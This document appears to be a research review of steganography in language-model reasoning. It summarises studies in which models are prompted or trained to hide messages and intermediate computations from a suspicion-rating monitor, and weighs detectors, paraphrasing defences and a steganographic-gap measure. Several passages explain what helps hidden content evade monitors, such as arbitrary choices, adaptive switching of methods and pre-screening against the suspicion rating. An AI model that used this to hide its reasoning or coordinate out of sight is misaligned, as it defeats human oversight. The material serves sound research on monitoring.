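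A model that hides something by itself can only do so through its weights, which can change the probabilities of words but can't control which word is randomly picked. Suppose a model would normally write "So" or "Right" with even odds, and a secret bit moves the probability of "So" to either 75 or 25 percent. Over many different secrets, "So" still appears half the time. But because the pick is random, each word reveals only 0.19 bits about the secret instead of 1. To convey the whole bit in one word, the secret would have to move the probability of "So" to either 100 or 0 percent.

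That certainty has a cost. Let $Q$ be the probabilities of a clean model, $P_m$ those of the hiding model when the secret is $m$, and $\bar P$ the average of $P_m$ over all secrets. Then

$$\text{average of } D(P_m \,\|\, Q) = I(M;S) + D(\bar P \,\|\, Q)$$

The left side is how far the model departs from the clean one, as measured by someone who knows the secret or can see the probabilities. (The order inside $D$ is the reverse of Cachin's and matches the penalty developers often use to keep a model close to its original version during training.) Every hidden bit adds at least one bit of departure. If the secrets vary at random, an observer who sees only the text can detect only the departure measured by the last term, which can be zero.

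This identity helps to settle a disagreement in the discussion of *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. The post suggested that training would push hidden information into the null space, where the penalty wouldn't apply. A commenter replied that no such space exists, because if the original model is equally likely to use either of two phrases and the new one always uses the first, the penalty still applies even though the meaning is the same. The post's writer argued that hiding information would still incur the smallest penalty where the model was already uncertain. Both points are right, since conveying one bit through a 50/50 choice adds 1 bit of departure from the original model, while conveying it through a 90/10 choice adds 1.74.

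A monitor would struggle to measure the departure, because it would need a clean model for comparison. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that building a reference set of harmless traces is circular, because one must first know which traces are harmless. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models. An earlier version of the same model is an imperfect substitute, because training that improves a model's reasoning also changes its probabilities almost everywhere.

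Greedy decoding hinders this sender less than it hinders someone who controls the sampling. It removes the random noise, so a model whose most probable word depended on the secret could convey a full bit with each such word. A monitor with a clean copy could spot the first word that differed, but without one it would have only a single trace, worded in one of many plausible ways.

The model may also be its own receiver. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...* (2025) describes steganographic reasoning as a model passing information to its future self, and notes that reinforcement learning can teach it to write and read the signals at the same time. Such a model wouldn't have to agree on a convention with a separate receiver or give anyone a copy of itself. But it would have to hide and read the information using the same limited computation that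 produces the visible trace, so it might hide far less than the text's entropy allows.

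## Whether models can use the room

Five bits is a very small message, equal to the entropy of about 26 tokens of an ordinary trace by the estimate for Qwen3-8B. In an experiment by Schulz and colleagues, a model learned to hide five given bits in its answers after about a hundred training updates. When it had to work out the bits as it wrote, it still couldn't hide them reliably after 760 updates. The answer type, hiding scheme and message size were the same in both cases, so a shortage of room can't explain the difference.

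According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. This may be because current training does little to reward it, because models have too little control over their traces, or because the ability is hard to learn. The researchers tried to isolate the last explanation by directly asking or training models to hide their reasoning.

### Sending a message and computing with it

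In the hidden reasoning tests, a model received an ordinary request, such as a mathematics question, and a second problem. It had to answer the request, hide each intermediate result of the second problem in that answer, and give the second problem's solution on a separate last line. The hidden messaging tests were the same, except that the prompt supplied the values to hide, so the model didn't have to compute them. In the encoded reasoning tests, the model worked only on the second problem and wrote its reasoning in a form that a reader couldn't follow.

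The monitor, GPT-5-mini, read each answer without the last line and rated how suspicious it looked from 1 to 10. In trials of the monitor, ordinary answers averaged at most 1.5, and answers with obviously unrelated material added averaged at least 7. Schulz and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or less as inconspicuous. The monitor wasn't given the hiding schemes, and a reader who knew them could have decoded most of them directly.

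The second problem always involved tracking something through a series of changes. In the simplest version, a switch starts in the "off" position and each instruction either flips it or leaves it alone. Only the number of flips matters, so a model can count them all at once without writing anything down.

In a harder version, a ball sits under one of five cups in a row. One move shifts every cup along by one place, with the last cup going to the front. The other swaps the first two cups and also the last two. If the ball starts in first place, a swap followed by a shift takes it to third, while a shift followed by a swap returns it to first. Because the order matters, the model can't just count moves. It could combine neighbouring moves into pairs, and then pairs into fours. But each doubling of the sequence needs another round, and a model has a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed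 conjecture in complexity theory is right, a long enough sequence forces the model to write down intermediate results. The prompting tests used ten moves, which need only four rounds, so the theory doesn't rule out solving those internally.

### Why a correct answer proves little

Schulz and colleagues measured how often each model solved the second problem with no written reasoning, and counted only an improvement on that baseline as evidence of hidden reasoning. If a model finds the ball 60 percent of the time both when it hides its working in an answer and when it has to reply at once, the hidden working hasn't helped.

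In the prompting tests, the switch problem was too easy for this comparison and left less room for improvement than the cups problem. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 45 of 50 sequences of ten instructions. With the best hiding scheme, it solved all 49 that the monitor classified as inconspicuous, but a 10-point gain from such a high baseline is weak evidence.

The baseline also varies a lot between models and tasks. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map with several equally long branches leading from a central point. The model was told the end point of one branch and had to name the first point on it, which meant tracing the branch back step by step. When models had to answer immediately, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned through fine-tuning to handle branches of up to five steps, and GPT-5.4 handled seven with prompting alone. Models that learned to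 write out the path handled 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

These figures can rise with different training and newer models. Xu and colleagues note that even small models have managed at least 15 steps internally after training on a mixture of short and long problems. AISI later measured a large increase in unwritten reasoning with GPT-6 Astra. A hidden task that one model can do only by writing out its steps may be easy for its successor to do internally, so each new model needs its own baseline.

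### Models wrote down values but didn't read them back

Schulz and colleagues first tried prompting eight frontier models. Hidden messaging was often both accurate and inconspicuous. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly hid 87 percent of values, each chosen from five possibilities, in text with an average suspicion rating of 1.2. In hidden reasoning, a model could be accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both. On the cups problem, no model did better with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning. Only GPT-5.5 benefited from encoded reasoning, and more worked examples didn't improve its hidden reasoning.

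The position of the errors suggests why. Models hid values accurately throughout the text when the prompt supplied them, but when models had to compute the values, the first few were correct and the rest were no more accurate than guesses.

This pattern is hard to explain if a model reads each hidden value back before computing the next. Finding the ninth value from the eighth takes one move, just like finding the second from the first, so occasional mistakes would accumulate, but accuracy shouldn't collapse after a few moves. The pattern makes more sense if the model works out the first few values internally and then just records them, which is hidden messaging. Accuracy would then collapse once the sequence is too long for the model to work out internally.

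Reinforcement learning gave the same result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that failed to hide five computed bits. Its final accuracy was 69 percent, close to the 70 percent average expected from a model that always gets the first two values right and guesses the other three. Qwen always got the first value right, but its accuracy was near chance from the third onwards.

The researchers' schemes might have suited this model badly, so they also let it design its own and gave it ten values to hide. It reached 98 percent accuracy in encoded reasoning within 100 updates and 99 percent in hidden messaging within 140. In hidden reasoning, it stayed between 54 and 59 percent from update 100 to the last test at update 280, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

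### Fine-tuning sometimes closes the gap

Reinforcement learning can reward hidden reasoning only if the model happens to produce some. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing the model finished examples of what it has to write. The table shows how many training updates each model needed to hide 95 percent of values correctly. The running sum in the table is the remainder after dividing the total of nine numbers by 3.

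| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: hidden reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

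Hidden reasoning succeeded in six of eleven cases and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many updates as messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 updates. There is no obvious pattern in which models succeeded. Qwen learned the sum but not the cups, and gpt-oss-120B did the reverse.

Some of the failures may have happened only because training stopped too early. Qwen got twice its messaging budget on the cups, although it had needed 20 times that budget on the sum. Even a limit of ten times, which the researchers used for gpt-oss-120B and Lightning-30B, would have stopped Qwen before it succeeded on the sum. Qwen got no nine-value sequence entirely right until update 4,300, and it got fewer than 10 percent right until about update 9,500. The share then rose above 90 percent within about 900 updates. A developer who checked for hidden reasoning during training could therefore see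 almost none for a long time and then a sudden jump.

In the successful runs, the models seem to have used what they wrote. Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value in Qwen's running sum and let the model continue. When they changed one of the first four values, between 2.5 and 45 percent of the later values followed the error, and the share rose with each position. When they changed a value further along, 80 to 95 percent did. So Qwen mostly recomputed short sums internally and relied on its hidden record for longer ones. Results for other models were less clear. On the same problem, Nemotron-3-Super's later values followed the error 28 percent of the time, returned to the correct sequence 43 percent of the time, and otherwise matched neither.

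Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model has to do too much in each pass: recover the last hidden value, update it, hide the result and continue a sensible answer to the visible request. Messaging doesn't require the model to recover or update a value, and encoded reasoning involves no visible request. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it fits the finding that models learned the separate skills quickly and the combination slowly or not at all.

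### Where hidden reasoning worked

The explanation also fits the main exception. In one set of tests, the visible task was to choose which of five items to pack within a weight limit by trying 24 random combinations and reporting the best. The hidden problem was the switch, with 24 instructions. GPT-5.5 hid all 24 values correctly and gave the right final position 92 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, it scored 46 percent, which is about chance. Prompting alone was enough for GPT-5.5, but none of the other eight models managed it.

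A shorter version with nine instructions was also easy to learn through reinforcement learning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had failed with ordinary mathematics answers, reached 100 percent accuracy within about 20 updates.

Those updates rewarded each correctly hidden value, which no ordinary training would do. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer and the avoidance of suspicion. The same model stayed at chance for all 40 updates. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100 percent by update 30, and its hidden intermediate values also became accurate, although nothing rewarded them directly.

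This is probably the most worrying result in the study, but the prompt still gave the model a hiding scheme, so the model only had to discover that using it helped. The answers were also not well hidden. Their suspicion rating averaged 5.2 over the run and about 4 near the end, above the researchers' cut-off of 3. The rating was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have brought it below the cut-off.

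### What kind of freedom matters

The packing answers had room for 24 hidden bits, but the ordinary answers also had room for the messages that models failed to compute. The packing task differed because the visible answer did not depend on which combinations the model tried. The model could choose combinations based on the hidden problem and still give a sensible answer, without having to think about the visible request at the same time.

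Total phrasing freedom is a poor measure of the risk from hidden reasoning, because some choices are easier to use for hiding content than others. Choosing between "So" and "Wait" and choosing which of two items to try first may each have 1 bit of entropy. But the connective can affect the next step of the argument, so the model would have to make the rest of its reasoning fit, which it wouldn't have to do for the order of arbitrary trials. Schulz and colleagues warn that the transcripts of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, and recommend that monitors look at them especially closely.

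How well a model can hide messages also depends on the method. *StegoBench* (2026) fine-tuned models to use 18 existing ways of hiding messages in text. Training worked for methods that rely on local choices of individual tokens, with error rates of 0.2 to 3.2 percent for the two most successful. Methods that required control over the text's structure or probabilities were far less reliable, and several broke down during training. The methods that come closest to the entropy limit need that control over probabilities, so a model that hides messages by itself may use much less of the room than someone who controls the sampling software.

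### Earlier signs of hidden reasoning

Two studies from 2025 seemed to show that models were closer to hidden reasoning than these results suggest. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues found that frontier models could send hidden messages. They also reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a two-valued state slightly better when prompted to hide its working, scoring 75.6 and 75.5 percent with two hiding methods, compared with 72.1 percent without either.

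Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain with seven models of similar ability, since GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The instructions for hiding repeated the explanation of the tracking problem, but the baseline prompt did not. Adding only that repeated explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. Compared with the improved baseline, one method had no advantage in any model and the other had an advantage in two.

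That advantage held up in a larger test but was small, at 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 for Qwen3-235B. The researchers couldn't recover the states from the text any better than by guessing, so the models hadn't hidden them there. Extra time to compute doesn't explain the gain either. On sequences of twelve changes, Qwen3-235B scored 58 percent when it tried to hide its working, 50 percent on the improved baseline, and 49 percent when it wrote an ordinary answer before giving the final state. Schulz and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that trying to hide each state makes the model go through the problem one change at a time, even though the text records nothing useful.

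Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect in a study by Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...* They gave a three-billion-parameter model a series of coin flips, described only by whether each landed on the same side as the last, and asked for the final side. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised the usual words for the two sides. In successful runs, the model learned substitutes for those words and kept tracking which side the coin was on.

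The substitutes affected the answer. The trained model answered correctly 98 percent of the time, but only about 55 percent when the researchers forced its trace to begin with an arbitrary substitute. Forcing the same opening words without a substitute left accuracy at 98 percent. In another experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to avoid characters' names while answering questions about stories, and it also replaced names that had never appeared in training.

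In the terms used here, this is closer to encoded reasoning than to hidden reasoning, although Skaf and colleagues call it steganographic because the monitor couldn't detect it and the model needed it. The monitor was only a list of forbidden strings, and the traces were still openly about coins. Some of the reasoning was barely encoded. When training penalised the usual ways to write multiplication, the model kept finding synonyms and similar symbols that any person could read.

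*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a forum post about the coin and multiplication experiments, reports that only one of three final runs on the coin task succeeded, even with settings chosen to encourage success. When a prompt suggested using substitutes, the model learned quickly and consistently, so its main difficulty was therefore discovering the idea. In Schulz and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models struggled even when the prompt gave them a complete scheme. The post also proposed comparing how hard encoded reasoning and message passing are to learn, and Schulz and colleagues later did much of this.

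### How far the results carry over to real traces

Schulz and colleagues tested answers rather than reasoning traces, and switched the models' normal reasoning off, so that limited control over traces wouldn't be mistaken for an inability to reason in hidden form. Hidden reasoning could be harder in real traces if models control them less well, but OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. It might be easier in one respect, because reasoning models have had a lot of practice computing from what they wrote earlier.

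Estimates of phrasing freedom concern rewording, which the study tested only lightly. The researchers needed schemes that a program could apply to existing text, which excluded any that reworded the answer. Models could use rewording when they designed their own schemes, but hidden reasoning still failed. Schulz and colleagues can't rule out a scheme that works in any text and is as easy to use as the packing choices, but they think one is unlikely.

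The hidden problems were also tiny. Planning a data theft would require a model to track far more than a ball under five cups, so failure on the small problem is reassuring about the large one. The results are less reassuring about the most capable models, because Schulz and colleagues only prompted the frontier models and used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning mostly on smaller ones. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the prompting tests, was also the only one to succeed at the packing task, and only the larger Qwen model learned from a reward for the final answer. Size alone is not enough, since Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, was still near chance on the running sum after twice its messaging budget.

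The prompting tests took place in July 2026, before the AISI results for GPT-6 Astra. If hidden reasoning is difficult because it requires doing too many things in one pass, it should be easier for a model that can compute more per token. Such a model would also have less use for hidden reasoning, since it could do more without a reasoning trace.

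## Finding hidden content from the text alone

Models can already hide short messages in ordinary-looking text, though most models fail to compute with what they hide. A monitor that has only the text can look for signs of such messages. It can also reword every trace, which destroys many hidden messages without having to detect them.

### How a detector scores a text

A text-only detector scores a text by how far it departs from what one would expect if it contained no hidden message, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. The detector doesn't have to decode any message. A lower threshold catches more hidden messages but also flags more texts that contain none.

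*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 detectors. Some use a language model to compute the surprisal of every token, then check the average, the variation, or the share of very unlikely tokens. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of texts with and without messages. They can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but may do badly on hiding methods or kinds of writing missing from their examples. The newest approach is to ask a general-purpose model whether anything looks out of place. One group showed ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asked it about a new sentence. Schulz and colleagues' monitor, which rated answers from 1 to 10, also used this approach.

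Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well detectors would work on reasoning traces. Of the 60 detectors, 46 were tested on tweets and 43 on film reviews, and Yan and colleagues list only five that can use large language models. Some test texts were also unrealistically easy to spot because the hiding program stopped writing as soon as the message was finished, so the text sometimes ended abruptly.

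A detector built to find known patterns can miss others. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models hide messages in 7,200 responses, and wrote programs to check whether each message could be reconstructed from the text. In 706 responses, the message was present in a pattern that the instructions hadn't specified. The researchers discovered some of these patterns only by examining the responses, even though they knew what each message was. A monitor wouldn't know the message, so a check that finds nothing doesn't show that a trace has no hidden message.

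### How much text a detector needs

Suppose a monitor knows the cover distribution exactly, and hiding a message causes a divergence of 0.001 bits per token. That is like replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 51.9 percent of the time, and tossing it once per token. The divergence adds up over the text, so by Cachin's bound a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least $2^{-0.001n}$ of messages spread over $n$ tokens. To get the miss rate down to 1 percent, it needs at least

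$$n = \frac{\log_2 100}{0.001} \approx 6{,}600 \text{ tokens}$$

Half the divergence would require twice as much text. With zero divergence, no amount of text is enough.

A practical detector needs more than this minimum. If the divergence is small and evenly spread, the evidence from many tokens adds up to roughly a bell curve, and the best possible detector needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(z_f + z_m)^2}{2D\ln 2}$$

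tokens. Here $D$ is the divergence per token in bits, and $z_f$ and $z_m$ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the false-alarm and miss rates. A rate of 1 percent corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so keeping both rates at 1 percent takes about 15,600 tokens. With only 6,600 tokens, a detector that missed 1 percent of messages would flag about a quarter of innocent texts.

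A single long trace might contain 15,600 tokens. If traces are only 300 tokens long, the monitor would have to combine 52 of them to get that many. The calculation assumes that every trace carries part of a message, and mixing in clean traces would weaken the evidence.

The bigger problem is that a monitor rarely knows the cover distribution. When researchers scored QwQ-32B's traces with a second model, the two models' average entropies differed by 0.71 bits per token on most of the text. That gap is 700 times as large as the signal. Entropy and divergence are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that errors in the monitor's estimate of the cover distribution could easily obscure the signal. Traces without hidden content also vary in density.

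### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hidden messages are rare. If one trace in 10,000 contains a message, a detector that catches every message but flags 1 percent of clean traces will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Dimgba and Williams cite a paper by Stefan Axelsson from 2000 that describes the same problem in computer intrusion detection.

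The general rule is

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

where $r$ is the share of traces with a message, $h$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of clean traces that it flags. Raising $h$ from 50 to 100 percent only doubles the ratio. To get one true alarm for every false one, the detector would have to lower $f$ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. By the bell-curve formula, that would take about 26,400 tokens per decision instead of 15,600.

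A second detector could help if it made different mistakes. If two detectors each flag 1 percent of clean traces independently, both will flag only 0.01 percent. But detectors that both react to unusual wording would often be wrong about the same traces.

These alarms are hard to check, because a sender who hides a message writes the trace to look ordinary, and a person who reads it may see nothing wrong. The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common hidden messages are. If a model had learned to hide something in most of its traces, for example, false alarms would be much less of a problem.

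### StegoGuard-LM

Dimgba and Williams tested how detection and rewriting work together in StegoGuard-LM (November 2026). Two seven-billion-parameter models answered conversational and technical questions in roughly 64 or 256 tokens. The researchers compared 104 clean answers with versions of them that carried hidden messages. One set hid one bit in every token by restricting which tokens the model could choose. Another hid one to four bits per answer in the choice of synonyms. A third used invisible characters, which a simple scanner found and removed every time.

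The main detector combined 17 measurements using logistic regression, which weights each measurement and adds them up. Ten were likelihood measurements, five from each of two small language models. Five more compared the two models' scores. The last two measured whether the answer addressed the question and how similar it was in meaning to a paraphrase of itself. The likelihood measurements contributed most to the detector's performance. In this comparison, the researchers tested the detector only on topics that were not in its training data.

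When the detector flagged an answer, another model rewrote it. The table shows the results for the two linguistic methods, out of 104 answers of each kind. "Stopped" means the study's decoder could no longer recover the whole message.

| | Always rewrite | Sensitive detector | Detector set for few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
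| Clean answers rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting nearly always destroyed synonym messages, but rewriting only what the cautious detector flagged made almost no difference. That detector flagged one synonym message and one clean answer, so an alarm was no evidence of a synonym message. At the sensitive setting, an alarm would roughly double the odds of a synonym message, for example from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The cautious detector was much more informative about token-choice messages, because an alarm would raise the odds of one from one in 10,000 to about one in 200.

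The amount of text each method changes probably explains much of the difference. The synonym method changes only a few words in an answer, while the token-choice method affects every token. But the token-choice method was also fairly crude. The study didn't test methods that preserve the model's probabilities, which could carry many more bits than the synonym method and leave no statistical trace.

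A sender can also switch to whichever method the defence handles worst. In a test with 48 answers, a sender that switched methods after each failure got its whole message through 12 times in the fourth round, compared with 6 for a sender that never switched, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Every success used synonyms. The detector had trained on many of the same answers, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

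A better decoder might have recovered content from some of the messages counted as stopped. In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, the models failed to recover 168 messages that the checking programs could reconstruct. For the token-choice messages, though, the bits that the decoder still returned after standard rewriting were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

### Removing the freedom instead of detecting its use

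Rewriting works because it takes the choice of wording away from the sender. Suppose a rewriter reads a trace, works out what it means, and writes a new version from the meaning alone. Anything that the new text reveals about a secret $M$ must then have come through the meaning:

$$I(M;\text{new text}) \le I(M;\text{meaning})$$

In the earlier example, the model could solve the pens problem by two methods and word each method in four ways. A perfect rewriter removes the 2 bits hidden in the wording and leaves the 1 bit in the method.

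Rewriting the text works just as well against a message with zero divergence. Such a message is perfectly concealed, but the monitor can disrupt it without finding it. If the monitor rewrites everything, the base rate of hidden messages no longer matters.

Real rewriters see the original words and tend to keep some of them, so how much hidden content they remove has to be measured. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made an early measurement in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They built the strongest hiding schemes they could, mostly using GPT-4, rather than waiting for models to learn to hide messages. They then had the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers. The rewriter has to be weak enough to trust, because one that could read the hidden messages might also preserve them.

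They estimated the surviving information from how often an $n$-bit message came through intact:

$$C = n - H_b(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here $f$ is the share of messages that the receiver recovers perfectly, and $H_b(f)$ is the entropy, in bits, of whether a given message is one of them. The formula treats all other messages as completely scrambled. A 30-bit message that the receiver recovers perfectly 5 percent of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula underestimates how much information gets through if some messages arrive partly intact, but two other estimates gave similar results.

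Rewriting almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden content per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is about half a percent of the entropy in answers by Llama 2, another model in the study, which had around 600 bits per kilobyte. The rewriter removed more hidden content when it was also given the question and instructions to keep only what was relevant to answering it.

Messages survived best when the rewriter mistook them for content. For example, some schemes hid bits in made-up acronyms and names, and a careful rewriter doesn't change names. To get through, a message has to be overlooked by the rewriter but noticed by the receiver. If each notices an $n$-bit message with probability $q$, independently of the other, about $nq(1-q)$ bits get through on average. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits if $q$ is 50 percent and 2.7 bits if $q$ is 90 percent.

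To catch such cases, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer looked, which exposed the obvious schemes. But the acronym scheme still got about 2 bits per answer past both defences when the sender checked its answers with the same rating and replaced any that looked too suspicious with innocent ones.

Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough depends on what the hidden message is for. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 45 kilobytes, so at that rate it could carry some 135 hidden bits, enough for about ten of the four-digit door codes. By comparison, a Qwen3-8B trace of that length has at least 1,900 bits of entropy. The forum post *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, which accompanied the paper, suggests training models to do a dangerous task with as little communication as possible, to learn how many bits the task requires. Explaining how to exploit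 a complicated software bug might take more than 200 bits. But a single bit might be enough for several AI systems to agree on when to act, and no realistic rewriter can be guaranteed to remove every bit.

Later work has found more hidden content that survives rewording. Shportko's colour code, which changes what sentences suggest as well as how they are worded, still carried about 14 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing. More generally, Zhou and May (2026) showed in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by the order or kind of reasoning steps can survive a change of wording.

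The inequality predicts this, since a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves any information the meaning carries. It could remove more by changing the reasoning too, but it would then be partly solving the problem itself, which a weak rewriter may not be able to do. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a program in which the order of two function calls could encode a bit. Swapping the calls safely can require a deep understanding of the rest of the code. One partial remedy is to penalise models for unusual choices wherever a standard one exists, which removes some of the freedom before the text reaches the rewriter.

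### What rewriting costs

At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's answers added about 5 percent to the cost. It also added about 50 percent to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

Rewriting lowered the quality score of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to general instructions by 8 percent, even when the answers contained no hidden message. The loss was very small for explanations of mathematics problems, where exact wording matters less than it does in a poem, for example.

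Rewriting a reasoning trace may also remove wording that the model relies on. Zhou and May found little sign of this. They removed the final answer line from traces by several open models and asked the same models to answer from what was left. Accuracy with reworded traces was within about 1 percentage point of accuracy with the originals. But the traces could still state the answer earlier, so some models may have copied it. Each model also rewrote its own traces in the main tests, and a weaker rewriter might do more damage.

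Liu and colleagues proposed a score for how much a model depends on its exact wording:

$$\text{Para} = \frac{\ln p_{\text{para}} - \ln p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\ln p_{\text{para}} + \ln p_{\text{orig}})}$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, and $p_{\text{para}}$ is the probability of the same answer after a reworded trace. The score is near zero if rewording makes no difference and approaches −1 if it makes the answer extremely unlikely.

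The score distinguished a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write its reasoning in a fixed code from one trained on ordinary traces. The difference was clearest early in training, and on one of the three tasks it later faded. Because the score depends on ratios of logarithms, small and large changes can produce the same value. A fall from 50 to 25 percent gives −0.33, and so does a fall from 99 to 98 percent, which would hardly matter in practice.

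A low score also doesn't prove that a trace contains a code. The rewriter may have garbled a number or dropped a condition, and models can be sensitive to wording for reasons unrelated to a code. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two seven-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when another model reworded the questions. This is only indirect evidence about traces, since the questions were reworded. The best evidence about traces when Roger and Greenblatt wrote their paper came from Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that rewording traces had little effect on mathematics and logic problems.

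The risk may be larger for today's reasoning models, whose traces sometimes contain passages that people can't read. Jose found that removing those passages lowered accuracy, so a rewriter that replaced them with readable text could lower it too. Developers would at least learn from such a drop that the model was using text they didn't understand.

Readers seem to lose little when reasoning is reworded. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether AI judges could still find the faulty step in a piece of reasoning after another model had rewritten that step. GPT-4.1 found it in 174 of 285 cases before the rewrite and 178 after, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 before and 168 after. The test changed only one step at a time, so the loss could be larger when a whole trace is rewritten.

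Developers can avoid the risk to the model's answers by letting it answer from its original trace and rewording only the copy that others receive. This disrupts messages to an accomplice but not messages the model leaves for itself. To disrupt those, the rewriter has to reword each part of the trace before the model continues reasoning. The model would then have to read the new text without its activations from the original wording, which could still carry the message. It would also lose any useful information in those activations that the new words don't convey.

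## Testing what a trace is used for

When the model itself may be the source of hidden content, comparing its traces with ordinary ones is hard because, as described earlier, nobody has a sample that is known to be clean. Odd wording isn't conclusive either. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, has written traces with very odd word choices, and it is unclear whether they were a code or an accident.

As an alternative, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose looking at how much the trace helps whoever reads it. A model that hides information in its trace presumably uses it later, so the trace should help the model more than it helps a reader who can't decode it.

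### Information that a reader can use

A trace in French contains the same information as its English translation, but someone who reads only English can't use any of it. Usable information is the information that a particular reader, with its own abilities, can extract from a text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues adapted it so that any score on a task can serve as the measure:

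$$I_{\text{reader}} = U_{\text{reader}}(\text{task and trace}) - U_{\text{reader}}(\text{task alone})$$

Here $U$ is the best average score the reader can achieve. If the score is accuracy, usable information is the number of percentage points the trace adds.

Translating the French trace into English adds nothing new, so it can't increase the Shannon information, but it greatly increases the usable information for the English reader.

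The steganographic gap is the difference between what the trace is worth to the model that wrote it and what it is worth to a trusted reader of similar ability:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{writer}} - I_{\text{reader}}$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{writer}}$ gives the share of the writer's benefit that the reader misses.

In one of the paper's experiments, the writer, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 32 percent of GSM8K's school word problems correctly without a trace and 91 percent with its own trace, a gain of 59 points. The reader was a copy of the same model that received the trace with about half the words scrambled. Its accuracy rose from 32 to 67 percent, a gain of 35 points. The gap was therefore 24 points, or 41 percent of the writer's gain. Both models had to answer immediately, so the reader couldn't make up for the scrambled words by working through the problem in writing.

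This approach doesn't require a cover distribution, and it can expose a message even if the text carrying it is statistically indistinguishable from that distribution. The size of the gap depends on how useful the message is for the task rather than how long it is. One hidden bit that indicates which of two answers is correct could produce a large gap, while a thousand hidden bits unrelated to the task, such as a watermark identifying the model's developer, would produce none.

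### Three trials of the gap

In the first trial, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues varied how much of the trace they scrambled. The writer always received the original. The table shows the gap on GSM8K, in percentage points, for a reader as capable as the writer and for a smaller reader with three billion parameters.

| Share of words scrambled | Gap with equally able reader | Gap with smaller reader |
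|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 |
| 20% | 2.7 | −5.5 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| 80% | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The gap rises smoothly, as it should. But the researchers created the difference themselves by giving the two models different texts, so the trial shows that the measure tracks a known loss of readability, not that it can detect a real code.

They also had to write out all the numbers as words first, because their scrambling method didn't change digits. Without that step, scrambling every word made little difference on a set of mostly math and science questions. The writer gained 27 points from the trace and the reader gained 24, probably because the reader could still find the answer among the digits. But when the researchers inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces and asked whether a trace contained one, the writer gained 37 points and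 the reader gained nothing. The gap between writer and reader therefore depends on the question asked, even when the scrambling is the same.

The second trial used models that wrote coded traces. The researchers trained three versions of a three-billion-parameter model to track coin flips, much as Skaf and colleagues had done. One version used ordinary words for the two sides of the coin, another used one substitute word for each side, and the third used two. When the ordinary version read the others' traces, it missed 70 percent of the benefit with one substitute per side and 92 percent with two. When a model read its own traces, it missed about zero percent.

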